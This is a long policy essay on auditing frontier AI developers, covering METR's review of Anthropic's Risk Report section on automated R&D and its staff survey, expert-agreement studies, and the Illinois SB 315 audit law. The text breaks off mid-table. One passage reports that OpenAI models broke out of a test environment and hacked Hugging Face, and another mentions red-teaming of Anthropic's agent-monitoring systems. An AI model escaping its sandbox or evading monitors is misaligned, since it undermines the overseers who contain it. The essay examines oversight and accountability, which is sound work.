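The case for a narrow scope also assumes that procedural checks need little technical knowledge. Homewood and colleagues partly agree. They think a Big Four firm could assess what they call structural information, such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, without help from domain experts. But they add that a review of these sources alone gives limited assurance, because reviewers see how the company intends to govern itself and may not notice where its practice has drifted.

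Reviewers can get closer to actual practice by examining logs, monitoring systems and test results, but they need to know more to do so. For example, to check that a developer tested a version of its model without safety training, a reviewer has to understand which version the log refers to and what training it had. Similarly, Anthropic's tests in 2024 left out some elicitation techniques, including best-of-N, and a reviewer who had never heard of best-of-N would not have noticed its absence unless it was on a checklist.

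The claim that checking procedure takes little expertise is therefore true of dates, signatures and meetings. Those checks are worth doing, but they are the least likely to reveal that a company is wrong about its model.

A good checklist reduces the need for expertise during the review, because experts can design the controls once and less specialised reviewers can then test them many times. This is probably the best argument for Homewood and colleagues' approach, and it works as long as the controls stay current. Keeping them current is hard when Anthropic went from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in five months.

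Recent practice has largely bypassed the accounting firms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two pilots in which evaluators worked inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

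The pilots are evidence that a very small team with the right skills can find substantive problems that a developer has missed, but also that those skills are scarce. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments at frontier developers, with evaluators judging whether the monitoring covers the agent activity that matters and reliably flags harmful behaviour. These assessments would take far more people than the pilots did, and Charnock and colleagues expect that some teams will have to draw on several organisations. Sophie Williams is the second author of both their paper and the paper on compliance reviews.

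Brundage and colleagues want to increase the supply of auditors by accrediting them and training academic researchers to work on audits. They would also give auditors who act in good faith some protection from lawsuits. Until there are more auditors, the shortage gives an accounting firm good reason to decline a question about biological weapons, but it gives a developer less reason to leave that question out of its audits, because the developer can hire someone else to answer it.

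### Adequate by what standard?

Even an expert auditor needs a standard to judge the evidence against. If an auditor reports that a company's safeguards are inadequate, the company can fairly ask what standard they fall short of. Without an agreed standard, the finding may be only one expert's opinion, and the company can look for another expert whose opinion suits it better.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI, and that current regulations contain few substantive standards, since most only require a company to have some kind of safety policy. The Frontier Model Forum adds that assessors design and analyse their studies in different ways, which makes the results hard to compare.

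Writing detailed standards quickly would bring back the box-ticking problem in another form. Once companies know exactly which measurements an auditor will take, they have a reason to improve those measurements whether or not their models become safer. Standards also tend to take years to update, while AI capabilities can change within months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to combine lasting goals with methods that auditors can change. This seems sensible, but it leaves much to the auditor's judgement, which was the original complaint.

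The scores from Stelling and colleagues are one attempt at an outside criterion for frameworks. Each score comes with a quotation from the framework and a reason, so a company can see what it lost points for. But a score of 34% cannot be converted into a level of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, without assessing its quality or whether the company kept it, and they list subjective judgement among the limitations of their scoring. A team that weighted the criteria differently would get different scores.

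The comparison between companies may be more useful to an auditor. A company that matched the highest-scoring of the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. A developer can more easily dismiss a rule borrowed from nuclear power as unsuitable for AI than a commitment that a direct competitor has already made.

### How often experts agree

If expert judgement determines adequacy, it matters how often experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied this for AI safety research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

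Baig and colleagues then measured how often a researcher preferred the same one of two proposals as the researchers in the other pair. They compared across pairs so that people who had just persuaded each other would not count as agreeing. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time overall. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about, and these made up less than a fifth of the total.

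The study's main figure is higher, at 77%, because it comes from 92 pairs selected so that a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A more conventional measure gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. Experts seem to agree fairly well when one proposal is clearly better and they feel sure about it, but hardly at all otherwise.

This is only indirect evidence about audits. The researchers were rating ideas for future experiments, whereas an auditor judges tests and safeguards that already exist. They could not run anything or question anyone. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal, as a commenter pointed out under the LessWrong post on *TASTE*. An auditor with weeks to work and access to the evidence should do better. But the agreement figures only measure whether researchers put two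 proposals in the same order, while an auditor has to decide whether a single safeguard is good enough, which may well be harder to agree on.

The reasons for the disagreements are more informative for auditing than the percentages. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More time would resolve many of these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Auditors would disagree in the same way about whether a filter will withstand untried attacks, though they could settle some of this by attacking the filter. A further 21% arose because researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. The nearest equivalent in an audit is disagreement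 about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

Some substantive findings hardly depend on opinion. If a developer claims that its model cannot do something and an auditor gets the model to do it, the claim provides the standard, and a second auditor can repeat the demonstration. The lack of standards is a much bigger problem when an auditor has to decide whether a refusal rate is high enough or a threshold low enough. The auditor can still report the measurement and explain the reasoning behind any verdict, so that readers can distinguish the evidence from the auditor's judgement.

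For the judgements that remain, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, and document their work well enough for someone else to repeat it. They also suggest that an oversight body, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, could give a second auditor the same access and compare the two sets of conclusions. This would measure agreement between auditors on real audits, where they have real evidence and more than ten minutes to review it.

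## METR's review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research

In the spring of 2026, METR assessed whether the evidence supported the conclusion in one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, about five pages on automated research and development (R&D). Anthropic excludes this kind of judgement from its annual review. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown it.

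### The claim and the tests behind it

The section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns AI models that could do most of the research in fields such as robotics, energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Anthropic fears that very fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries, and that models with dangerous goals could exploit the technology they were helping to develop. It thinks the stakes could be several times higher than for any other threat in the report. Even so, it rated the current risk of catastrophe "very low".

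That rating depends entirely on Anthropic's belief that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not fully automate R&D in key fields and was not close to doing so. The company's evidence came from AI research, the field it understands best, which it treated as an early proxy for the others. On that basis, Anthropic considered the risk low without having to show that its safeguards would contain a more capable model.

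To support that determination, Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher at the company. Its automated tests were no longer conclusive. The model was at or near saturation on one internal set of machine-learning tasks, the point where scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish a good model from a better one. A second set, based partly on scaled-down research projects, had a "rule-out threshold" of 0.6, which the designer of the tests had chosen by judgement. A score below that threshold would have counted as evidence that the model could not match an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613.

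That score removed one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking that the model could not do the job, but it does not prove that the model could, since a scaled-down project leaves out much of what a researcher does. Opus 4.6 solved an average of about 21 of 45 hard software problems, which left plenty of room for improvement, although fixing software is only part of research. Anthropic had also tracked the pace of improvement across its models and thought it had been fairly steady for about a year, but had low confidence in that estimate. METR concluded that the determination rested primarily on a survey of Anthropic's staff.

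### The staff survey

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. It deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as researchers. Some of the respondents' experience was with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

Staff are worth asking because they use the model on real work and see failures that don't show up in benchmarks. They reported that it could not manage itself through an ambiguous week-long task and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities. The typical respondent thought it could not replace a junior colleague. Staff still estimated that it made them more productive, by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling of output.

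On the main question, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five participants initially chose something else, and Anthropic contacted them. In the model's system card, the document it publishes with each release, Anthropic wrote that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and the Risk Report states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

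| | Under 50% | Another answer | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First responses | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As summarised in the Risk Report | 16 | 0 | 0 |

### Objections to the survey

METR rated each of its objections as minor, significant or critical, and found no critical issues. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not overturn the key conclusion. A critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion.

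METR rated the answer options a significant issue. Suppose every respondent saw a 40% chance that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. All of them would choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic could truthfully report that nobody thought the model met the threshold. If they all thought the chance was 1%, the results would be the same. The survey could show whether staff considered replacement more likely than not, but a rating of "very low" needs much stronger evidence. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people enter any percentage.

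Better options would not help if people's estimates are poor, which METR also rated a significant issue. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical that people judge such effects accurately. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might do with better elicitation. This is hard for Anthropic to fix, because nobody has used a new model for long.

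The non-answer was another significant issue in METR's original review. It was only one of 16 responses, but Anthropic presented the result as unanimous, and readers are likely to give a unanimous result more weight.

METR rated the follow-up as a minor problem. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic also followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk, so it could correct only misunderstandings that made the risk look higher. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it received only summaries of the exchanges.

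The survey's framing was also a minor issue. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety framework that would require stronger safeguards, and its opening line described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" that level. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months, so an employee could easily tell which answer the company expected.

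The two remaining minor issues were the small sample and a missing word. If nobody in a random sample of 16 holds a view, up to 17% of the wider group could still hold it, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's sample was not random, so the true share could be even higher. Anthropic had also asked staff about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding but left that word out of the Risk Report, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

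These ratings seem about right. The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey of 16 people covered everything from 0% to 50%, and surveying more people would not have narrowed that range.

### Objections to the argument

METR had two further significant objections that would apply even to a perfect survey. The first concerns the use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. If AI could automate a dangerous part of biology before it could automate AI research, a finding that it could not yet automate AI research would be falsely reassuring. METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the order, but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic could have compared AI with human experts in several fields, or run controlled trials of how much AI helps in each. Although METR is a specialist reviewer and had access to private material, it did not investigate the question deeply because it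 lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

The other objection is that AI could make research much faster without fully automating it. Models might do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while humans only choose the research direction. A survey about replacing researchers could correctly find that this was not full automation, even if AI progress sped up enormously.

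This may be METR's strongest point, because Anthropic accepts the premise elsewhere in the same section, where its recommendations for the industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Anthropic judged that its models did neither, but most of its evidence was about automation. Its best evidence on acceleration was the estimate of steady progress, in which it had low confidence. The median respondent's claim to have doubled their output shows why Anthropic needed to address dramatic acceleration separately. The claim does not establish that such acceleration had occurred, since people may overestimate their gains and writing code faster does not make every experiment finish sooner.

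METR recommended that Anthropic also report measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power over time and how much it spends on the various inputs to AI research.

### The original and updated reviews

METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27. The original assesses the Risk Report as it stood that day. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would disclose the non-answer and restore the word "modest", so it dropped one significant and one minor issue. This left no significant issues with how Anthropic presented its evidence.

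METR kept its other seven objections and its verdict. Both expected corrections would improve Anthropic's description of the survey but add no evidence about the model. METR published the two versions of its review together and recommended the original to readers. This was sensible, because anyone who saw only the updated review could easily miss that Anthropic had first presented a non-answer as a "no".

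### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting the case for it

METR also rated the main claims in the section, separating the quality of the reasoning from its own view of whether the claim was true:

| Claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very near full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Agree |
| This is sufficient to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
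| The risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
| It would still be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |
| Anthropic must expand its Risk Reports if it becomes less confident of the model's limits | Sufficient | Agree |

The second row explains much of the split verdict. METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but was not convinced that the conclusion followed from the starting point.

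METR reached the same conclusion for different reasons, relying substantially on evidence from outside the report. In work separate from the review, METR had estimated the "time horizon" of several Claude models, which measures how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, with no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Anthropic privately supplied further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but insufficient without the outside evidence. Based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

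Much of this outside evidence appeared after the release. Anthropic could not have known in February that months of public use would pass without such reports. So METR's agreement in May shows that the conclusion was probably right, but not that Anthropic had good enough grounds when it made the decision.

Reviewers also cannot count on evidence from public use. There is none for a model that a company keeps to itself, such as "Model 2", which Anthropic disclosed in August and had no plans to release, according to Constantin. For a released model, the evidence arrives only after the public has borne the risk. The absence of reports is most convincing as evidence against something as conspicuous as fully automated science. A company whose research had become twice as fast might have good commercial reasons not to announce it.

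The outside evidence also affected the severity ratings. METR wrote that without this evidence, it would probably have asked for much more information and, if the answers had not reassured it, rated some issues as critical. A flaw that might otherwise be rated "critical" can therefore be rated "significant" when the reviewer knows from other sources that the conclusion is true, so "no critical issues" does not mean that the reviewer found the developer's reasoning sound.

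METR was less critical in its March review of a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and called several supporting claims weak, but it did not call the evidence as a whole inadequate.

The argument's inadequacy matters even if its conclusion about Opus 4.6 is true, because an argument that would read the same whether or not the model is dangerous gives little protection. Suppose Anthropic runs the same survey on a later model that can replace an entry-level researcher, before staff have learned how to get the best out of it. The staff might give the same answers, and Anthropic could write the same five pages.

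### What a procedural review could have recorded

Anthropic's log of policy changes records no procedural review of this determination, so what a procedural reviewer would have reported has to be inferred. Besides the capability report and the executives' decision, the reviewer could probably have confirmed that Anthropic ran its tests and collected 16 survey responses, and could have checked that the Risk Report contained an assessment of automated R&D. All of this would support a finding that Anthropic followed its procedure.

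The score of 0.613 might have caused more discussion. A reviewer would notice that the model had passed a threshold, but this would be a breach only if a rule tied the determination to that test, and Anthropic treated the test as one of several sources of evidence. The reviewer would have had to accept the move from the test to the survey, because whether the survey was a good enough replacement is a substantive question.

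By contrast, anyone who compared the 16 responses with the sentence in the Risk Report could have found the discrepancy involving the non-answer without knowing anything about AI. METR learned of it from Anthropic's correspondence. A careful procedural reviewer with the raw responses might therefore have caught one of the issues METR considered significant, if the review covered the accuracy of the company's summary. It is unclear whether Anthropic's promise to have its "main procedural commitments" checked extends to this.

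A procedural review could not have raised METR's other objections, because no rule required an answer option below 50%, neutral wording or a separate argument about acceleration. Anthropic could now turn some of METR's advice into controls that a procedural reviewer could check. For example, it could require every such survey to offer a "<1%" option and every follow-up to include some people who gave the reassuring answer.

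If the inference is right, one reviewer of this determination could have correctly found that Anthropic followed its procedure, a second that its argument was inadequate, and a third that its conclusion was true. Only the second reviewer's finding would have given Anthropic a reason to improve its evidence before the next model.

### What the review took

METR had some practice at this. In October 2025, it had published METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. The review of automated R&D still took nine weeks from start to publication:

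- **March 6:** Anthropic gave a small team at METR a private document with further evidence, and the review officially began.
- **March 25:** METR sent a draft list of its disagreements.
- **April 14:** METR sent a draft of the review.
- **April 27:** METR sent the original and updated versions.
- **May 8:** METR published both.

The private document included an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions with details of the follow-up. METR could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR also used material it had received for its review of the sabotage report, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

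METR needed to see the survey questions to assess the survey properly. The Risk Report did not disclose that the lowest answer option was "<50%" or that the survey's opening line mentioned ruling ASL-4 out or in. A reader with only the public version could have worried about the small sample, which METR considered a minor problem, but would have missed the more serious problem with the answer options.

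The process was slow for a review of five pages. Anthropic's current policy asks external reviewers for comments within 30 days, and METR took 39 to send its first full draft. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the February report's claims nor METR's agreement applied to it. METR might have worked faster with a larger team, but some of the time went on exchanges with Anthropic, which more reviewers would not necessarily shorten.

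Anthropic also had considerable control over publication. Under a mutual nondisclosure agreement, it could check the review for sensitive information and redact it, although METR could disclose that redactions had been made. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto the review, but METR was free to tell people throughout that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Anthropic deserves credit for making no redactions and allowing publication of a review that called its evidence inadequate. Even so, a reviewer who knows that the company can block publication may soften a criticism without being asked, and no disclosure about redactions would reveal that. METR said it wanted companies to have only the right to redact in future.

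A reviewer who holds a developer's secrets must also be able to protect them. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. *Updates* also lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, for risk assessments and other work. METR could disagree with Anthropic's argument and still reach a conclusion partly because it had its own research on what models can do. An accounting firm with the same private documents would have had much less evidence on which to base a conclusion.

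### Later reviews with more access

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, but thezvi noted that it had not done so. METR reviewed two sections anyway. For the section on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the section on automated R&D, Anthropic also provided extensive private data. METR disclosed that Anthropic had a right to redact non-public information from this second review, but METR did not mention a veto.

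With this access, METR could do more than examine Anthropic's argument. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) directly addressed how much AI was speeding up research at the company, a question the February report had mostly passed over. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. According to his summary, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research.

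This supports METR's earlier objection that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. It may also cast doubt on Anthropic's February estimate that progress had been steady, since the faster period began in October 2025. But an average over the whole period does not show when the increase started, and much of the increase may have come from models later than Opus 4.6. In November, METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low.

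Outside evidence may not make up for a weak argument so easily next time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's own tests of public models and warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure, the same problem that had led Anthropic to turn to its staff survey.

Private data can fill some of the gap, but it is harder to publish. In November, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. Although METR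 had seen far more of the company in November than in May, readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. In May, they could follow its objections to the survey and decide whether they agreed.

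## The Illinois audit law

METR could review Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic agreed to it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish the auditor's report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It is better known as SB 315 and is the first American law to require such audits.

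The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The Act covers catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

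### What the auditor has to report

The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each
- any recommendations for improving the developer's "policies and processes for ensuring compliance"
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to be responsible

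The auditor must also describe the methods and information used, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", which includes having employed or contracted with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has worked with such experts could therefore qualify. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year.

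The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act refers to materials and does not mention access to the model, so an auditor who wants to run tests would have to argue that a compliance audit requires testing.

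Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators apparently expected the state to hold some, but the audit clause does not require developers to provide them.

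Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. A developer can incur them by skipping the audit, making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or failing to comply with its own framework. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, though it could lead the attorney general to discover one. Private parties could also try to use a published report in other lawsuits.

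These are small sums for the companies involved. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost, so the first fine would hardly deter a developer that wanted to skip the audit, though the publicity might.

### Which duties the audit covers

Law firms describe the audit differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe a check of compliance with the Act's obligations in general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as limited to the Act's "framework requirements", as does Wilson Sonsini. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes a check against the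 developer's own framework. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the auditor as "examining model risks and mitigations", which sounds like a substantive audit.

The Act calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10, "Frontier AI framework". Morrison Foerster and Wilson Sonsini therefore come closest to describing the audit's scope. Extending the scope to the whole Act is too broad, because the rules on reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and registering with the state are in other sections. The audit clause does not mention examining a model's risks.

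The developer's own framework is slightly too narrow, because Section 10 also contains other duties. A large frontier developer must:

- publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards (which the Act calls "mitigations"), the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification
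- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and their results
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use
- redact published documents only for permitted reasons
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework

An auditor could therefore compare a developer's public summary of its evidence with the evidence itself. Anthropic's February Risk Report shows why this is useful, because it presented 15 answers and one non-answer as a unanimous result.

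### When an assessment exists but is poor

The Act requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must then comply with its own description, so how demanding the duty is depends largely on what the developer wrote. The Act does not directly require the developer to show that its safeguards work.

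Suppose a developer promises in its framework to "assess whether our safeguards are effective before each release". The day before a release, an employee sends the model 20 forbidden requests from an old public list, and it refuses them all. The employee writes a one-page assessment concluding that the safeguards are effective, and an executive signs it. But anyone could have gotten answers by rephrasing the requests.

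On a narrow reading, the developer has complied, because it made an assessment before the release and an executive reviewed it. Much of the Act's wording supports this reading. A framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, and the Act does not require the approach to be reasonable or effective. The auditor's recommendations are about ensuring compliance, which is not the same as reducing risk. *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, takes this narrow view and calls the audit "relatively modest" because it does not evaluate a model's capability or the adequacy of its safeguards.

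On a broad reading, the developer has not complied. Twenty stale requests cannot show whether the safeguards are effective, so the developer has not assessed what it promised to assess. The Act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a token exercise does none of these. The broad reading also helps explain why the Act requires auditors to have access to technical experts, whom they would not need just to check dates and signatures, although some procedural checks need expertise too.

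The Act's provision on federal law is another argument for the broad reading. A developer can comply with the Act by following a designated federal regime, but only if that regime requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", under rules at least equivalent to those in Illinois. This suggests that legislators expected Illinois auditors to audit the risk assessment itself. But the same sentence of the Act mentions audits of incident reporting, which the Illinois audit clause does not cover, so it is only weak evidence of what that clause means.

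The most plausible reading is between the two, but closer to the narrow one. An auditor can report a deviation when the work falls short of what the developer promised in its framework, and this includes an assessment that could not answer the question it was meant to answer. But an auditor cannot report a deviation just because a better method exists. If the employee had spent two weeks on a competent set of attacks and missed a clever one, the developer would still have complied.

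The ban on misleading statements could take an auditor further, into judging whether a developer had enough evidence for its claims. Suppose the same developer announces that its safeguards are effective. The statement is false and, on a subject this serious, probably material. The developer has a defence if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest developer easily meets the first condition, but the second depends on whether 20 old requests were enough evidence for the claim. METR asked a similar question about Anthropic's staff survey.

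So the Act can lead an auditor to substantive questions, but a developer can avoid them by claiming less. For example, it could truthfully write "We assessed our safeguards before release" without claiming that they work. A cautious auditor might also leave lawyers to judge whether a statement is reasonable, and check only that the company has a process for approving what it publishes.

### What internal controls and auditing standards add

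The assessment of internal controls gives the auditor more discretion than the verdict on compliance. A "detailed assessment" would normally cover the design of the controls as well as their operation. The word "empowerment" also suggests this broader scope. If a company's head of safety signs every assessment but cannot delay a release, an auditor could reasonably report that the company has designated someone without empowering them.

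In the example of the 20 requests, the auditor could criticise the developer because nobody with experience of attacking models had checked the employee's method. The auditor could include this criticism in the report even after concluding that the developer had substantially complied. The section on controls may therefore be the most informative part of an Illinois audit report.

However, these controls are mainly for making sure the company follows its framework. Latham & Watkins suggest they could include a chief AI safety officer, board oversight, procedures for escalating incidents, internal compliance reviews and a process for changing the framework. A company could have all of these and still test its models badly.

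The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the profession's rules on matters such as independence, planning and evidence. Such rules should stop an auditor from accepting an executive's word as proof that a test took place. They do not specify how many attacks a safeguard should withstand. If the firms that evaluate models can agree on best practices, those might eventually fill that gap.

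The Act does not require the state to write rules for audits. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency could issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without that guidance, the first auditors and their clients will have to set the scope of audits in their contracts, and a client worried about penalties has a reason to prefer a narrow scope.

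### The audit clauses in earlier bills

Legislators in California and New York had already tried to require audits, in very similar words. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required an auditor to check "compliance with the requirements of this section" every year from 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (the RAISE Act) contained the same phrase when a senator introduced it in March 2025.

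The surrounding duties were much stronger, though. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original RAISE bill had similar duties. To judge compliance, an auditor would have had to decide whether the safeguards were appropriate and the remaining risk unreasonable. An audit under the same phrase would therefore have been substantive in those states, while in Illinois it is mostly procedural.

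| Bill | What the auditor would judge | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Compliance with duties that included reasonable care, appropriate safeguards and no release at unreasonable risk | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill |
| RAISE Act (New York, as introduced in March 2025) | Compliance with duties that included appropriate safeguards and no deployment at unreasonable risk | New York enacted the law without audits |
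| SB 53 (California, July 2025 amendments) | Compliance with the developer's own safety protocol, from 2030 | Legislators dropped the audit by September 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Compliance with the section on frameworks, from 2028 | Became law |

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its audit requirement never became law. In his veto message, he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

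In New York, opponents objected more directly to audits. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* specifically cited the annual audits as part of an unworkable burden on developers. The NYU Stern Center attributes the audit clause's removal to months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which replaced the original text, has sections on transparency, reporting and violations but none on audits.

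California's second attempt was much more modest. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), proposed audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but delayed them until 2030 to let the "nascent industry of AI auditors" grow. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, called it "fundamentally the basis of this bill" that developers would define their own protocols and then have to follow them. By September, the audit requirement had been removed. The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns".

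This history supports the narrow reading of the Illinois Act. Its drafters had legislative models that required reasonable care and appropriate safeguards, but they followed the enacted version of SB 53, which has neither duty, and added an audit clause. Illinois therefore restored the audit that California had dropped, two years earlier than California had planned, but not the duties that would have made the audit substantive.

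### Rewarding modest promises

Penalising developers for failing to comply with their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Schwab, a research associate at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, makes this objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*. Schwab argues that developers will write frameworks to minimise the risk of a noncompliance finding when they should be minimising the risk of a catastrophe. The same argument applies in Illinois, where the law also penalises such failures.

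Two hypothetical developers release similar models in 2028, one under a strict framework and the other under a weak one.

| | Strict framework | Weak framework |
|---|---|---|
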